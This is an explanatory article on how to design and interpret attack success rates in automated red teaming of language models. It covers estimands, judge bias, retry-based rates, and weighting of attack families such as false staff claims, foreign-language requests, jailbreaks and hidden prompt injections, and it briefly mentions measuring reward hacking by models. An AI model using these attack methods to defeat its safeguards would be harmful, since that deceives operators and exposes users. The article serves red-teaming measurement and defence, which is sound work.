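# Choosing the attack distribution in automated red teaming as a statistical design problem

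## What an automated red-teaming test measures

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods. AI developers took the practice from computer security teams, who use it routinely. In AI the attack is usually a piece of text. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teams as often looking for inputs that make an AI system misbehave.

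Automated red teaming uses software, usually another language model, to generate attacks, because it can write far more of them than a person could. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of the harmful results sought, that count as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an ASR. Researchers use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. But the rate depends on the attack distribution, which whoever designs the test must choose by deciding which attacks the software tries and in what proportions.

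### The steps of a test

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic procedure. One language model writes test inputs, the model under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers.

In an invented example, a museum runs a chatbot for visitors and a treasure hunt for children. The museum has told the chatbot not to reveal the answers to the hunt's riddles or the code that opens the prize box. A tester wants to know how well the chatbot keeps these secrets. The target is the chatbot, including its settings and any filters around it. Obtaining a riddle answer is one goal, and obtaining the code is another.

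The tester gives an attacker model a goal and a general approach: ask outright, falsely claim to work at the museum, or ask in a foreign language. Each approach is an attack family, a group of attacks that work similarly and that the tester treats as one unit. The attacker model writes a message and the chatbot replies. Then a judge, here a short program that knows the secrets, records 1 if the reply reveals the secret and 0 if not. After 1,000 rounds, the tester divides the number of successes by 1,000.

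In Petri, a widely used tool, the attacker model (called the auditor) simulates the target's working environment, including the user, the software tools and what those tools return. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) allowed its auditors 60 turns for each audit.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

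The museum might run this exercise to find examples of leaks, so that it can fix them, or to learn how often the chatbot leaks.

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have separate names for these tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any disturbance that makes the system break its safety requirements. It defines failure probability estimation as computing the chance of such a failure under a probability model of the disturbances, which engineers build from expert knowledge or data.

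Falsification needs no probability model. If the chatbot gives the prize code to one person posing as a curator, the museum has learned that the chatbot can leak the code, however the tester found that message. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and largely exempt it from their criticism of success rates. But even a list of forty such failures would not show how often attacks succeed.

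A rate is an average over a set of conversations, so it depends on which conversations are included. The chatbot might leak in one conversation in ten thousand with ordinary visitors and in one in five with teenagers who try to make it leak for fun, and both rates would be correct.

In practice, tools built for one use come to be used for the other. Petri began as an aid to exploration, and researchers later extended it to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Slater and colleagues varied the background material given to the auditor, kept the target model fixed within each comparison, and measured scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier benchmark runs. In another, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when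 the auditor had a real codebase to draw on. Someone looking for failures would keep the higher-scoring setup, but there is no obvious reason to prefer either score as a measure of frequency.

### The rate as a weighted average

The choices behind a rate become visible in a formula:

R = Σ w(a) π(g) p(a,g)

Here a is an attack family, g is a goal, and the sum runs over every pairing of the two. The weight w(a) is the share of attempts that come from family a, and π(g) is the share aimed at goal g. Each set of weights adds up to 1. The term p(a,g) is the chance that an attempt from family a achieves goal g. The formula assumes that the tester picks the family and the goal independently. If some families apply only to some goals, a joint weight for each pairing replaces the product w(a) π(g).

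Suppose the museum's tester splits attempts equally between the two goals and uses these values:

| Attack family | Weight w | Chance of obtaining a riddle answer | Chance of obtaining the prize code | Average over goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking outright | 0.50 | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Falsely claiming to be staff | 0.25 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Asking in a foreign language | 0.25 | 12% | 8% | 10% |

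Then R = 0.50 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 10% = 8%.

The chances in the table are averages, because two messages from the same family can differ a good deal in how likely they are to succeed. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to the same target, whose answers varied at random. Many attacks almost never worked, while others succeeded fairly often. Each attack therefore has its own success probability, and p(a,g) is the average of these probabilities over the messages the attacker model tends to write.

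The meaning of ASR also depends on what counts as one trial. Wan and colleagues define ASR as the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many published rates are instead the share of goals achieved, sometimes after hundreds of attempts at each goal. For those rates, p(a,g) must mean the chance of at least one success within the allowed number of attempts.

The values of p depend on the target, the attacker model and the rule for success. Whoever assembles the test usually chooses the weights w. *AutoRISE* (2026), for instance, starts from nine attack techniques with "configurable mixing weights", so the person who configures the program sets them. A tester who never thinks about weights still sets them through the number of prompts included from each family. If a collection has 200 prompts from one family and 20 from another, the first family gets ten times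 the weight, even if the only reason for the difference is that its prompts were easier to collect.

### Samples and errors

The tester never observes R, but estimates it using the ASR. R is the rate across the population, which here means all the messages that the attacker model could write under the chosen weights, together with the chatbot's possible replies. The ASR is the rate in the sample, the 1,000 exchanges that took place. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats AI evaluation in general this way, as inference about a population mean.

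Suppose R is 8% and the program picks the family and goal afresh at random for each attempt. If 86 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the ASR is 8.6%. Another run might give 7.5%. Variance measures this scatter between runs. Its square root, the standard deviation, is √(R(1 − R)/n) for n independent attempts, or about 0.9 percentage points here. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many attempts.

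A confidence interval expresses the scatter as a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard deviations on either side, which gives 6.9% to 10.3% for the museum. The 95% means that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain R.

Bias is an error that pushes every sample in the same direction, so extra attempts do not reduce it. The judge is a common cause. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is then

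TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the museum's judge recognises 90% of leaks and also flags 5% of harmless replies, a true rate of 8% gives an expected ASR of 11.8%. Running a million attempts would make the interval very narrow but would not correct this error. Measured rates for two systems may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two.

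Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on identical answers to measure how much the choice of judge matters. For 520 answers from Llama-3, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. The rate was 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. When the true rate is this low, a few dozen misjudged answers are enough to multiply the measured rate.

Bias also arises when the sample comes from a different population than the one the claim is about. A tester with 40 stored messages may want the rate for only those 40, or may want to estimate the rate for all similar messages. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates these two aims for question-and-answer benchmarks and notes that the broader one needs wider confidence intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Even the wider interval is valid only if the stored items resemble the larger population.

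### When no attempt succeeds

The museum now rewrites the chatbot's instructions, and the tester runs 300 new attempts with the same weights. None succeeds, so the ASR is 0%. The usual interval formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which is too narrow.

A better approach is to ask how large R could be without making this result surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability R and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − R) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small R, ln(1 − R) is close to −R, so R is about 3/n. After 300 attempts with no success, the 95% upper confidence limit on R is therefore about 1%.

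Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, gets an upper limit of 0.37% instead of 0.3% after 1,000 cases with no events, because he uses a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end. He also calculates that an investigator needs 229 trials to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one event that happens once in 100 trials.

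The rule requires independent draws from the population of messages, and ten messages sent 30 times each are not 300 independent draws. A judge that misses leaks will also produce clean runs, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. The limit also applies only to R as a whole. Only about 75 of the museum's 300 attempts involved a false claim to be staff, so the limit for that family alone is 3/75, or 4%. Perez and colleagues likewise describe a test without failures as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

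Still, some certifiers have not asked for a limit of this kind. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a security certification scheme for medical devices that relied on a fuzzer, a program that feeds a device many generated inputs. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. If the scheme had required a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, the rule of three would call for about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure.

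### Why search is different from sampling

All of this arithmetic assumes that the program draws each attempt without regard to earlier results. Many red-teaming programs instead use those results to choose attempts that are more likely to succeed.

Perez and colleagues tested one chatbot in two ways, using the same judge for both. First they sent it half a million questions sampled from a language model, and it gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them. Then they trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The rate rose to over 40%, and 78% of the questions now contained the same word. Training had concentrated the questions on one weak spot. The 40% figure is accurate for the trained question-writing model, but it doesn't show how often questions from any other source would draw offensive replies.

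Search also breaks the interval formulas, because the attempts are no longer independent. *STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing, calls the resulting error adaptive sampling bias and finds it largest at the beginning of a campaign, when discoveries come quickly and the program changes its strategy most. Nobody can estimate R from the program's successes unless the program records how far it has tilted the draws towards failure, as rare-event methods do. The rule of three fails for the same reason, so its 1% limit does not apply to a search that finds nothing in 300 attempts. If the search is a good one, that result may still be more reassuring than finding nothing in 300 random draws.

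A tester can get a valid success rate from a search program by treating each complete search as a single trial. The tester draws goals at random from the population of interest, runs a fresh search of fixed length on each, and calculates the share of goals on which the search succeeds. That share estimates how often an attacker with the same program and number of tries would achieve a goal from that population, not how often a single message would work.

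## Deciding which failure rate to estimate

Before running the test, the designer has to choose an estimand, which is the exact quantity that the measured rate should estimate, defined over a population of attacks and goals. It could be, for example, the failure rate per message or the failure rate per complete search.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the idea with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about other patients, and it assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to compare. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, nobody would accept the conclusion, however many patients took part. Yet well-cited red-teaming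 papers make similarly mismatched comparisons.

### The probabilistic threat model

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system and what they are able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues add probabilities to it. Their probabilistic threat model has three parts:

- The success criteria are a rule that takes a request and the target's reply and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
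- The goal distribution gives the probability of each goal. It is the π of the weighted average in the previous section.
- The conditions cover whatever limits or helps the attacker, such as the number of tries, knowledge of the target and the method of attack. The weights w on attack families belong here.

For the museum, a success could be any reply from which a visitor could work out a riddle answer or the prize code. The attacker could be equally likely to seek either one. The attacker could be a visitor who uses the public chat window, cannot see the chatbot's instructions, and gives up after ten messages. Once these choices are written down, the success rate has a definite value that the test can estimate.

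Success criteria can be precise and still useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A more common mistake is to count every reply that is not a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which translated each request into rarely used languages, achieved 96.0% of goals when success meant only that the reply contained no refusal phrase. The figure was 2.7% when a language model also scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

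Smaller choices, such as the score needed to count as a success, also affect the measured rate. Wan and colleagues had a judge score a set of replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

The target's settings also belong in the definition. In one of Anthropic's evaluations without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.8% of the time in its normal mode and 31.5% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. For Claude Opus 5, the success rate fell slightly with extended thinking, from 4.30% to 3.70%.

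### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that together justify comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands makes sense given the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its estimand, without bias from the judge or from unrepresentative goals.

Using the same test on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new version of a model on data that includes the benchmark, the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. A fair comparison can also sometimes use different tests. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxic speech but different procedures for English and French.

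### Four rates and the decisions they serve

The average rate per attempt, called R in the previous section, is 8% for the museum's chatbot. It is useful when the decision depends on how many failures to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the average failure probability by the number of requests the deployed system will handle. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 leaks a secret and the museum has 20,000 conversations a year, it should expect two leaks a year.

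This works only if the rate comes from conversations like the ones in deployment. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions hidden in emails, webpages and files gave an average attack success rate of 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such figures describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

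Attackers who fail can usually try again, which is the reason for ASR@N, the share of goals achieved at least once within N tries. Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent. By the same reasoning as in the rule of three, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392 tries, even though the chance of success on each try stays the same.

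Because p differs between goals, the tester has to apply the formula to each goal and then average the results. Suppose the museum's attacker picks a new family and writes a new message for every try. From the earlier table, each try then has an 11.5% chance of getting a riddle answer and a 4.5% chance of getting the prize code. Over ten tries these chances grow to 71% and 37%, so ASR@10 is 54%. Putting the overall average of 8% into the formula would give 57%. Averaging p first always gives too high a figure when p differs between goals, and the error is larger when p differs more.

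The error can be large. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99.9% within 50 attempts. Either some test cases were much harder to attack than others, or the attempts were not independent. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

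ASR@N is the rate to use when deciding whether to limit retries or block users after repeated refusals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses "ASR" without a suffix for ASR@1, the rate for a single try. For attackers who need a method that works every time, *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all N tries succeed, which has probability pᴺ. An attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

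The worst-family rate is the highest success rate among the attack families. For the museum it is 20%, the rate for visitors who falsely claim to be staff. This is the relevant rate if attackers are likely to know which approach works best, and it shows a developer which weakness to fix first.

An attacker can still achieve more than the best single attack's success rate, because different attacks may succeed on different goals. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack in nine configurations against Mistral-7B, with 100 goals. The average success rate was 39.7% and the best configuration reached 69%, but for 88% of the goals, at least one of the nine configurations succeeded. Choosing the best attack can also introduce an error, because the highest of several measured rates is probably a little too high by chance. Chouldechova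 and colleagues therefore distinguish between scoring the best attack on the goals used to develop it and scoring it on new ones.

The last of the four rates is the chance of any failure in a deployment of a given size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it aggregate risk. They start from the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that one sampled answer to that exact prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. For Q queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_Q, the aggregate risk is

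1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_Q).

The reasoning is the same as for ASR@N, except that each try is now a different query. If the queries arrive independently from one population, the average probability is enough to calculate the risk before they arrive. With a one in 10,000 chance of a leak per conversation and 20,000 conversations a year, the museum has an 86% chance of at least one leak in a year.

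Developers typically test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model can therefore pass its test and still be almost certain to fail at some point after deployment. Jones and colleagues consider aggregate risk especially important for release decisions when a single failure could be catastrophic, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

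| Estimand | Museum's value | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per attempt | 8% under the test's weights | How many failures to plan for, if the test resembles real use |
| ASR@N | 54% for N = 10 | Whether to limit retries |
| Worst-family rate | 20% | Which weakness to fix first, and whether the system can withstand an informed attacker |
| Chance of any failure | 86% for 20,000 ordinary conversations | Whether to release a system when one failure is too many |

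### A comparison of one answer with 392

Much of the research on these rates concerns jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The original study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

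Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answers. The researchers drew 8 answers with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the judge decided whether it was a success. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of text to add to the request. The researchers ran 500 steps of this search for each request and then drew a single answer.

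The 0.89 is therefore roughly an ASR@392, and the 0.31 is an ASR@1. By the formula above, an attack that works once in a hundred tries would have an ASR@392 of 0.98, so the two numbers do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the older method 392 chances, by trying 392 of the strings its search produces along the way.

Counting answers is arguably unfair in turn to the older method, which uses a lot of computation on its single attack. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that equal numbers of answers do not mean equal amounts of computation. A study that wants to compare methods at equal computation has to define the budget as computation and give both methods the same amount.

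Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to find out where the high rate came from. They used the same 100 requests and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and drew 49 answers to every request in each of the 49 settings. They also tried raising the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, above the values used in the original study.

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero.

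Suppose that 20 out of 100 requests always produce a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer is then 20%, whether we sample one answer per request or 49. If instead every request produces a harmful answer a fifth of the time, that share is still 20% with one answer but almost 100% with 49. Most of the advantage of Generation Exploitation came from sampling many varied answers, not from settings that made each answer more likely to be harmful.

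A study of 17 jailbreaks on eight models gave the attacks about 50 tries at each goal, but its baseline was only one answer to each unaltered request. In a separate re-run, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and drew 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new attack should at least beat the unaltered request when both get 50 tries.

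These models date from 2023, and their success rates don't measure the safety of current systems. The same measurement problem affects any system whose answers vary, even at ordinary settings. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model at the default temperature of a common program for running models. With one answer per request, there were no successes under their stricter judge. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests had at least one success under that judge, and an informal manual check gave a share of about 42%.

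They also reversed a ranking of two attacks on another model, Vicuna. An attack that rewrites requests step by step had a 64% success rate when it could draw up to 25 answers per goal, compared with 32% for an attack based on fictional scenarios that could draw only one. When both could draw at most five, the fictional scenarios had a 66% success rate and the rewriting attack 16%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

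### Goals that break no rule

A test can have a well-defined estimand and still use the wrong goals. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without a jailbreak, these requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering many of the requests would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One request was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten requests on political activities in detail with OpenAI's policy from the time. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Many were questions about whether the model could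 do something forbidden, rather than requests to do it. The original study had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as evidence that the models violated the policy.

Such requests put part of π on goals that no attacker needs to pursue. Suppose 10% of the museum tester's attempts accidentally ask about opening hours. The chatbot always answers these questions, and the judge counts every helpful answer as a success. If the rate for real secrets is 8%, the measured rate becomes 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100%, or 17.2%. The museum could then cut the measured rate to 7.2% by making the chatbot refuse to give its opening hours, even though this would not protect any secrets.

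Comparisons between categories have a related problem. If the requests about crime are blunt and those about adult content are mild, a system will seem more vulnerable on adult content even if it handles both equally well. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable when the goals in each category follow what real users ask. The rates then show which kind of failure is more common in use, but not whether the system is inherently weaker in one area.

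### When a test needs no estimand

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt existence proofs from their argument, so a tester who only wants to find a failure can skip most of this. That tester still needs success criteria to judge whether what the target did was a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a calculation to show how different finding a failure is from estimating a failure rate. Suppose that a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and that a test with 520 independent prompts finds exactly one failure. If the failure is genuine, it proves that the system can fail. But one failure in 520 prompts favours the 0.5% rate by almost seven to one, because a system with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. Finding no failures would have favoured 0.5% by nearly 14 to one, but it would have been almost no evidence about whether the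 system could ever fail.

### Signs that nobody fixed the estimand

When a published report gives a failure rate without a clear denominator, the reader cannot tell whether it is a percentage of attempts or of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code.

A missing attempt budget causes similar trouble. VentureBeat compared what developers had published in 2026 about attacks through hidden instructions. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 in its coding and computer-use tests. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering only its connectors to other services. Google had published no such test for Gemini 3, so readers could not rank the three models from those documents.

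A report may also omit its success criteria. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm, another 18 left it to the judge model, and only five developed their own. Borrowing a definition is reasonable if it fits the claim, but the report should state which one it uses. If unaltered requests succeed very often, either the target is weak or many of the goals are harmless, and reading a few dozen of the goals will usually show which.

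Other signs are in the results tables. Some attacks may have had more tries than others, or the baseline may have had only one. A headline figure may come from the best of many configurations. Maple and colleagues tested 36 versions of an attack that encodes its requests, and the best reached 81% on a model where the average was 16%. An average over several attacks may or may not include unaltered requests. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, including them lowered the average from 68.3% to 62.1% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success.

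Readers can correct some of these faults by recalculating the rate for the estimand they need, if the testers recorded every attempt, including the goal, the attack, the target's settings and the judge's decision. Chouldechova and colleagues found the existing records insufficient for their case study, so they had to run the experiments again.

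## How the weights on attack families change the result

The average rate per attempt depends on the weight w that the tester gives to each attack family. Two testers who measure every family perfectly can therefore still disagree about which system is safer. Suppose they test two models against three families and find these failure rates, where a failure is an attempt that achieves its goal:

| Attack family | Model 1 | Model 2 |
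|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 |

One tester gives each family a weight of one third. The other has the attack logs of a similar system, in which 90% of attacks came from A, 8% from B and 2% from C. With those weights, Model 1's average is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.025,

and the same sum for Model 2 gives 0.038. The results are:

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model that looks safer |
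|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.17 | 0.12 | Model 2 |
| Weights from the logs | 0.025 | 0.038 | Model 1 |
| Worst-family rate | 0.40 | 0.25 | Model 2 |

The ranking can reverse because Model 1 does better against A and Model 2 does better against B and C. If Model 2 also failed only 1% of the time against A, it would be at least as good against every family, and no set of weights could put Model 1 ahead. Before arguing about weights, it is worth checking whether one model is at least as good as the other against every family.

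When neither model is better throughout, the tester can work out which weights would change the ranking. Subtracting Model 2's average from Model 1's gives

−0.02 w(A) + 0.02 w(B) + 0.15 w(C).

If B keeps its 8% weight and the other two families share the rest, this difference is zero when C's weight is about 9.9%. Someone choosing between the models therefore only needs to know whether C's share of attacks is above or below about 10%.

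### Equal weights and the division into families

Equal weights need no data, and anyone can reproduce them. A developer who commits to them in advance can't adjust them later to favour its own product. Composite scores for other quantities often use equal weights too. For example, the alignment index in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* weights its four dimensions equally.

The trouble is that equal weights depend on how the tester divides attacks into families. Suppose C consists of attacks in foreign languages, and another tester lists French, Thai and Swahili as three families. If each has the same failure rates as C, there are now five families, and the averages rise to

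(0.01 + 0.10 + 3 × 0.40) / 5 = 0.262 for Model 1, and

(0.03 + 0.08 + 3 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.172 for Model 2.

The models and attacks are the same, but C now has 60% of the weight instead of a third. Splitting a different family can reverse the ranking. If the tester splits A into ten families with the same rates and leaves C whole, the averages are 0.050 for Model 1 and 0.053 for Model 2.

There is rarely one natural way to divide attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a classification of prompt injection, or attacks through instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads, with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classification serves to guide the paper's attacks and to count which techniques work, not to weight an average. But a tester who did average over it would get three different results by giving equal weight to each class, each technique or each sub-technique.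 The results weighted by technique or sub-technique would also shift whenever researchers added newly discovered techniques.

A partial remedy is to fix the weights of the top-level families and divide each weight among the parts below it. If C keeps its third and each of its three languages gets a ninth, the averages stay at 0.17 and 0.12. This protects the result against later subdivision, but somebody still has to choose the top-level families and justify weighting them equally.

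### Weights from observed attacks

Software reliability engineers use an operational profile, a list of the things users do with a program and how often they do each one. If testers draw their test cases in those proportions, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. The 90%, 8% and 2% in the example are an operational profile for attacks.

Weighting each attack family by its share of logged attacks makes the average an estimate of how often real attacks will succeed, which equal weights don't provide. If the operator expects 10,000 attacks a year in the same proportions, it can expect about 250 successes against Model 1 or 384 against Model 2. It could use these figures to decide how many people to employ to handle incidents.

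But attackers look for inputs that break a system, which people who use a payroll program don't usually do. The logs record what attackers tried against an older system. An attacker who discovers that C works 40% of the time against Model 1 has a good reason to stop using A, and once C reaches a tenth of all attempts, Model 1 is no longer the safer choice. The weights are most trustworthy when attackers cannot easily tell what works, or when most of them copy the same few methods without adapting them.

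Logs also contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose the operator's filters detect every attack from A and B but only one in six from C. Then for every 90 attacks from A and eight from B, there were 12 from C, rather than the two logged. The corrected averages are 0.059 for Model 1 and 0.058 for Model 2, so the ranking narrowly reverses again. The families that evade detection may well also be the ones that work best, in which case weights based on the logs are too low for the most dangerous attacks.

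Operators of new systems have no logs, and the mix in a published benchmark is a poor substitute. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual benchmarks for agent defences include only two to four of their six attack classes. Structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in the curated collections.

Public competitions are another source. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from testing AI models with attacks from red-teaming contests, estimated in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Contestants attack live systems and change their methods when they fail, which makes their attacks more realistic than a fixed list. But what they try depends on the contest's rules and on what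 the other contestants are doing, so the mix of attacks may not match what an operator would see.

Whatever their source, weights that a developer knows about also affect what it chooses to fix. With the weights from the logs, cutting Model 2's failure rate against A from 0.03 to 0.01 lowers its average failure rate by 0.018. Eliminating every failure against C, where the model is weakest, lowers the average by only 0.005, so a developer that wants a better score will work on A.

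That could leave C no better or make it worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added generated attacks to a model's safety training, but the attacks clustered around two templates. The success rate of an attack family not included in the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Weights from severity and expert judgement

An operator may care less about how many attacks succeed than about how much harm they do. Severity usually depends on the goal: leaking the museum's prize code is worse than leaking a riddle answer. It can also differ between families, if one family tends to produce vague answers and another complete ones. To include it, the tester multiplies each term of the weighted average by the harm that a success would cause:

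expected harm per attempt = Σ w(a) s(a) p(a),

where s(a) is the average harm from a success with family a, and p(a) is that family's failure rate.

In the example, suppose a success through A or B causes one unit of harm. With the weights from the logs, Model 1 has the lower expected harm if a success through C causes less than about 5.5 units, and Model 2 has the lower expected harm if it causes more. If a success through C causes 20 units, the expected harm is 0.177 for Model 1 and 0.133 for Model 2, although fewer attacks still succeed against Model 1.

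This measure fits many decisions better than a plain rate, but it requires severity values that are hard to defend. Nobody can say with much confidence whether one kind of misuse is ten or a thousand times worse than another, and a very large value for one family will dominate the sum. The result is also no longer a percentage of attempts. Some scores weight attacks by severity alone, without accounting for how often each attack occurs. Such a score can express priorities, but it estimates neither a failure rate nor the expected harm.

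Experts can estimate either frequencies or severities, and their judgement may be the only option for attacks that nobody has yet seen in use. They can also allow for how attackers are likely to respond to a new defence, which old logs cannot show. The main objection is that experts disagree, and there may be no data to settle their disagreements.

Suppose three experts all give B a weight of 8% but give C weights of 1%, 5% and 30%. Model 1 comes out safer under the first two sets of weights, and Model 2 under the third. If the tester averages the experts' weights, C gets 12%, and Model 2 comes out safer, with a failure rate of 0.060 compared with 0.064 for Model 1. The average therefore hides the fact that Model 1 is safer under two of the three experts' weights. Reporting the three results separately would show the reader that Model 2 ranks first in the average only because of the third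 expert's weight for C.

Experts also set weights unintentionally by writing more prompts of some kinds than others. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, contains 500 adversarial prompts written by experts. A designer could separately ask the experts to estimate how often each kind of attack occurs, and could then reweight the prompts to match.

### Reporting the worst family without weights

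The worst-family rate does not depend on the weights. In the example it is 0.40 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2, whatever attackers have done in the past. Splitting C into three families with identical rates leaves it unchanged.

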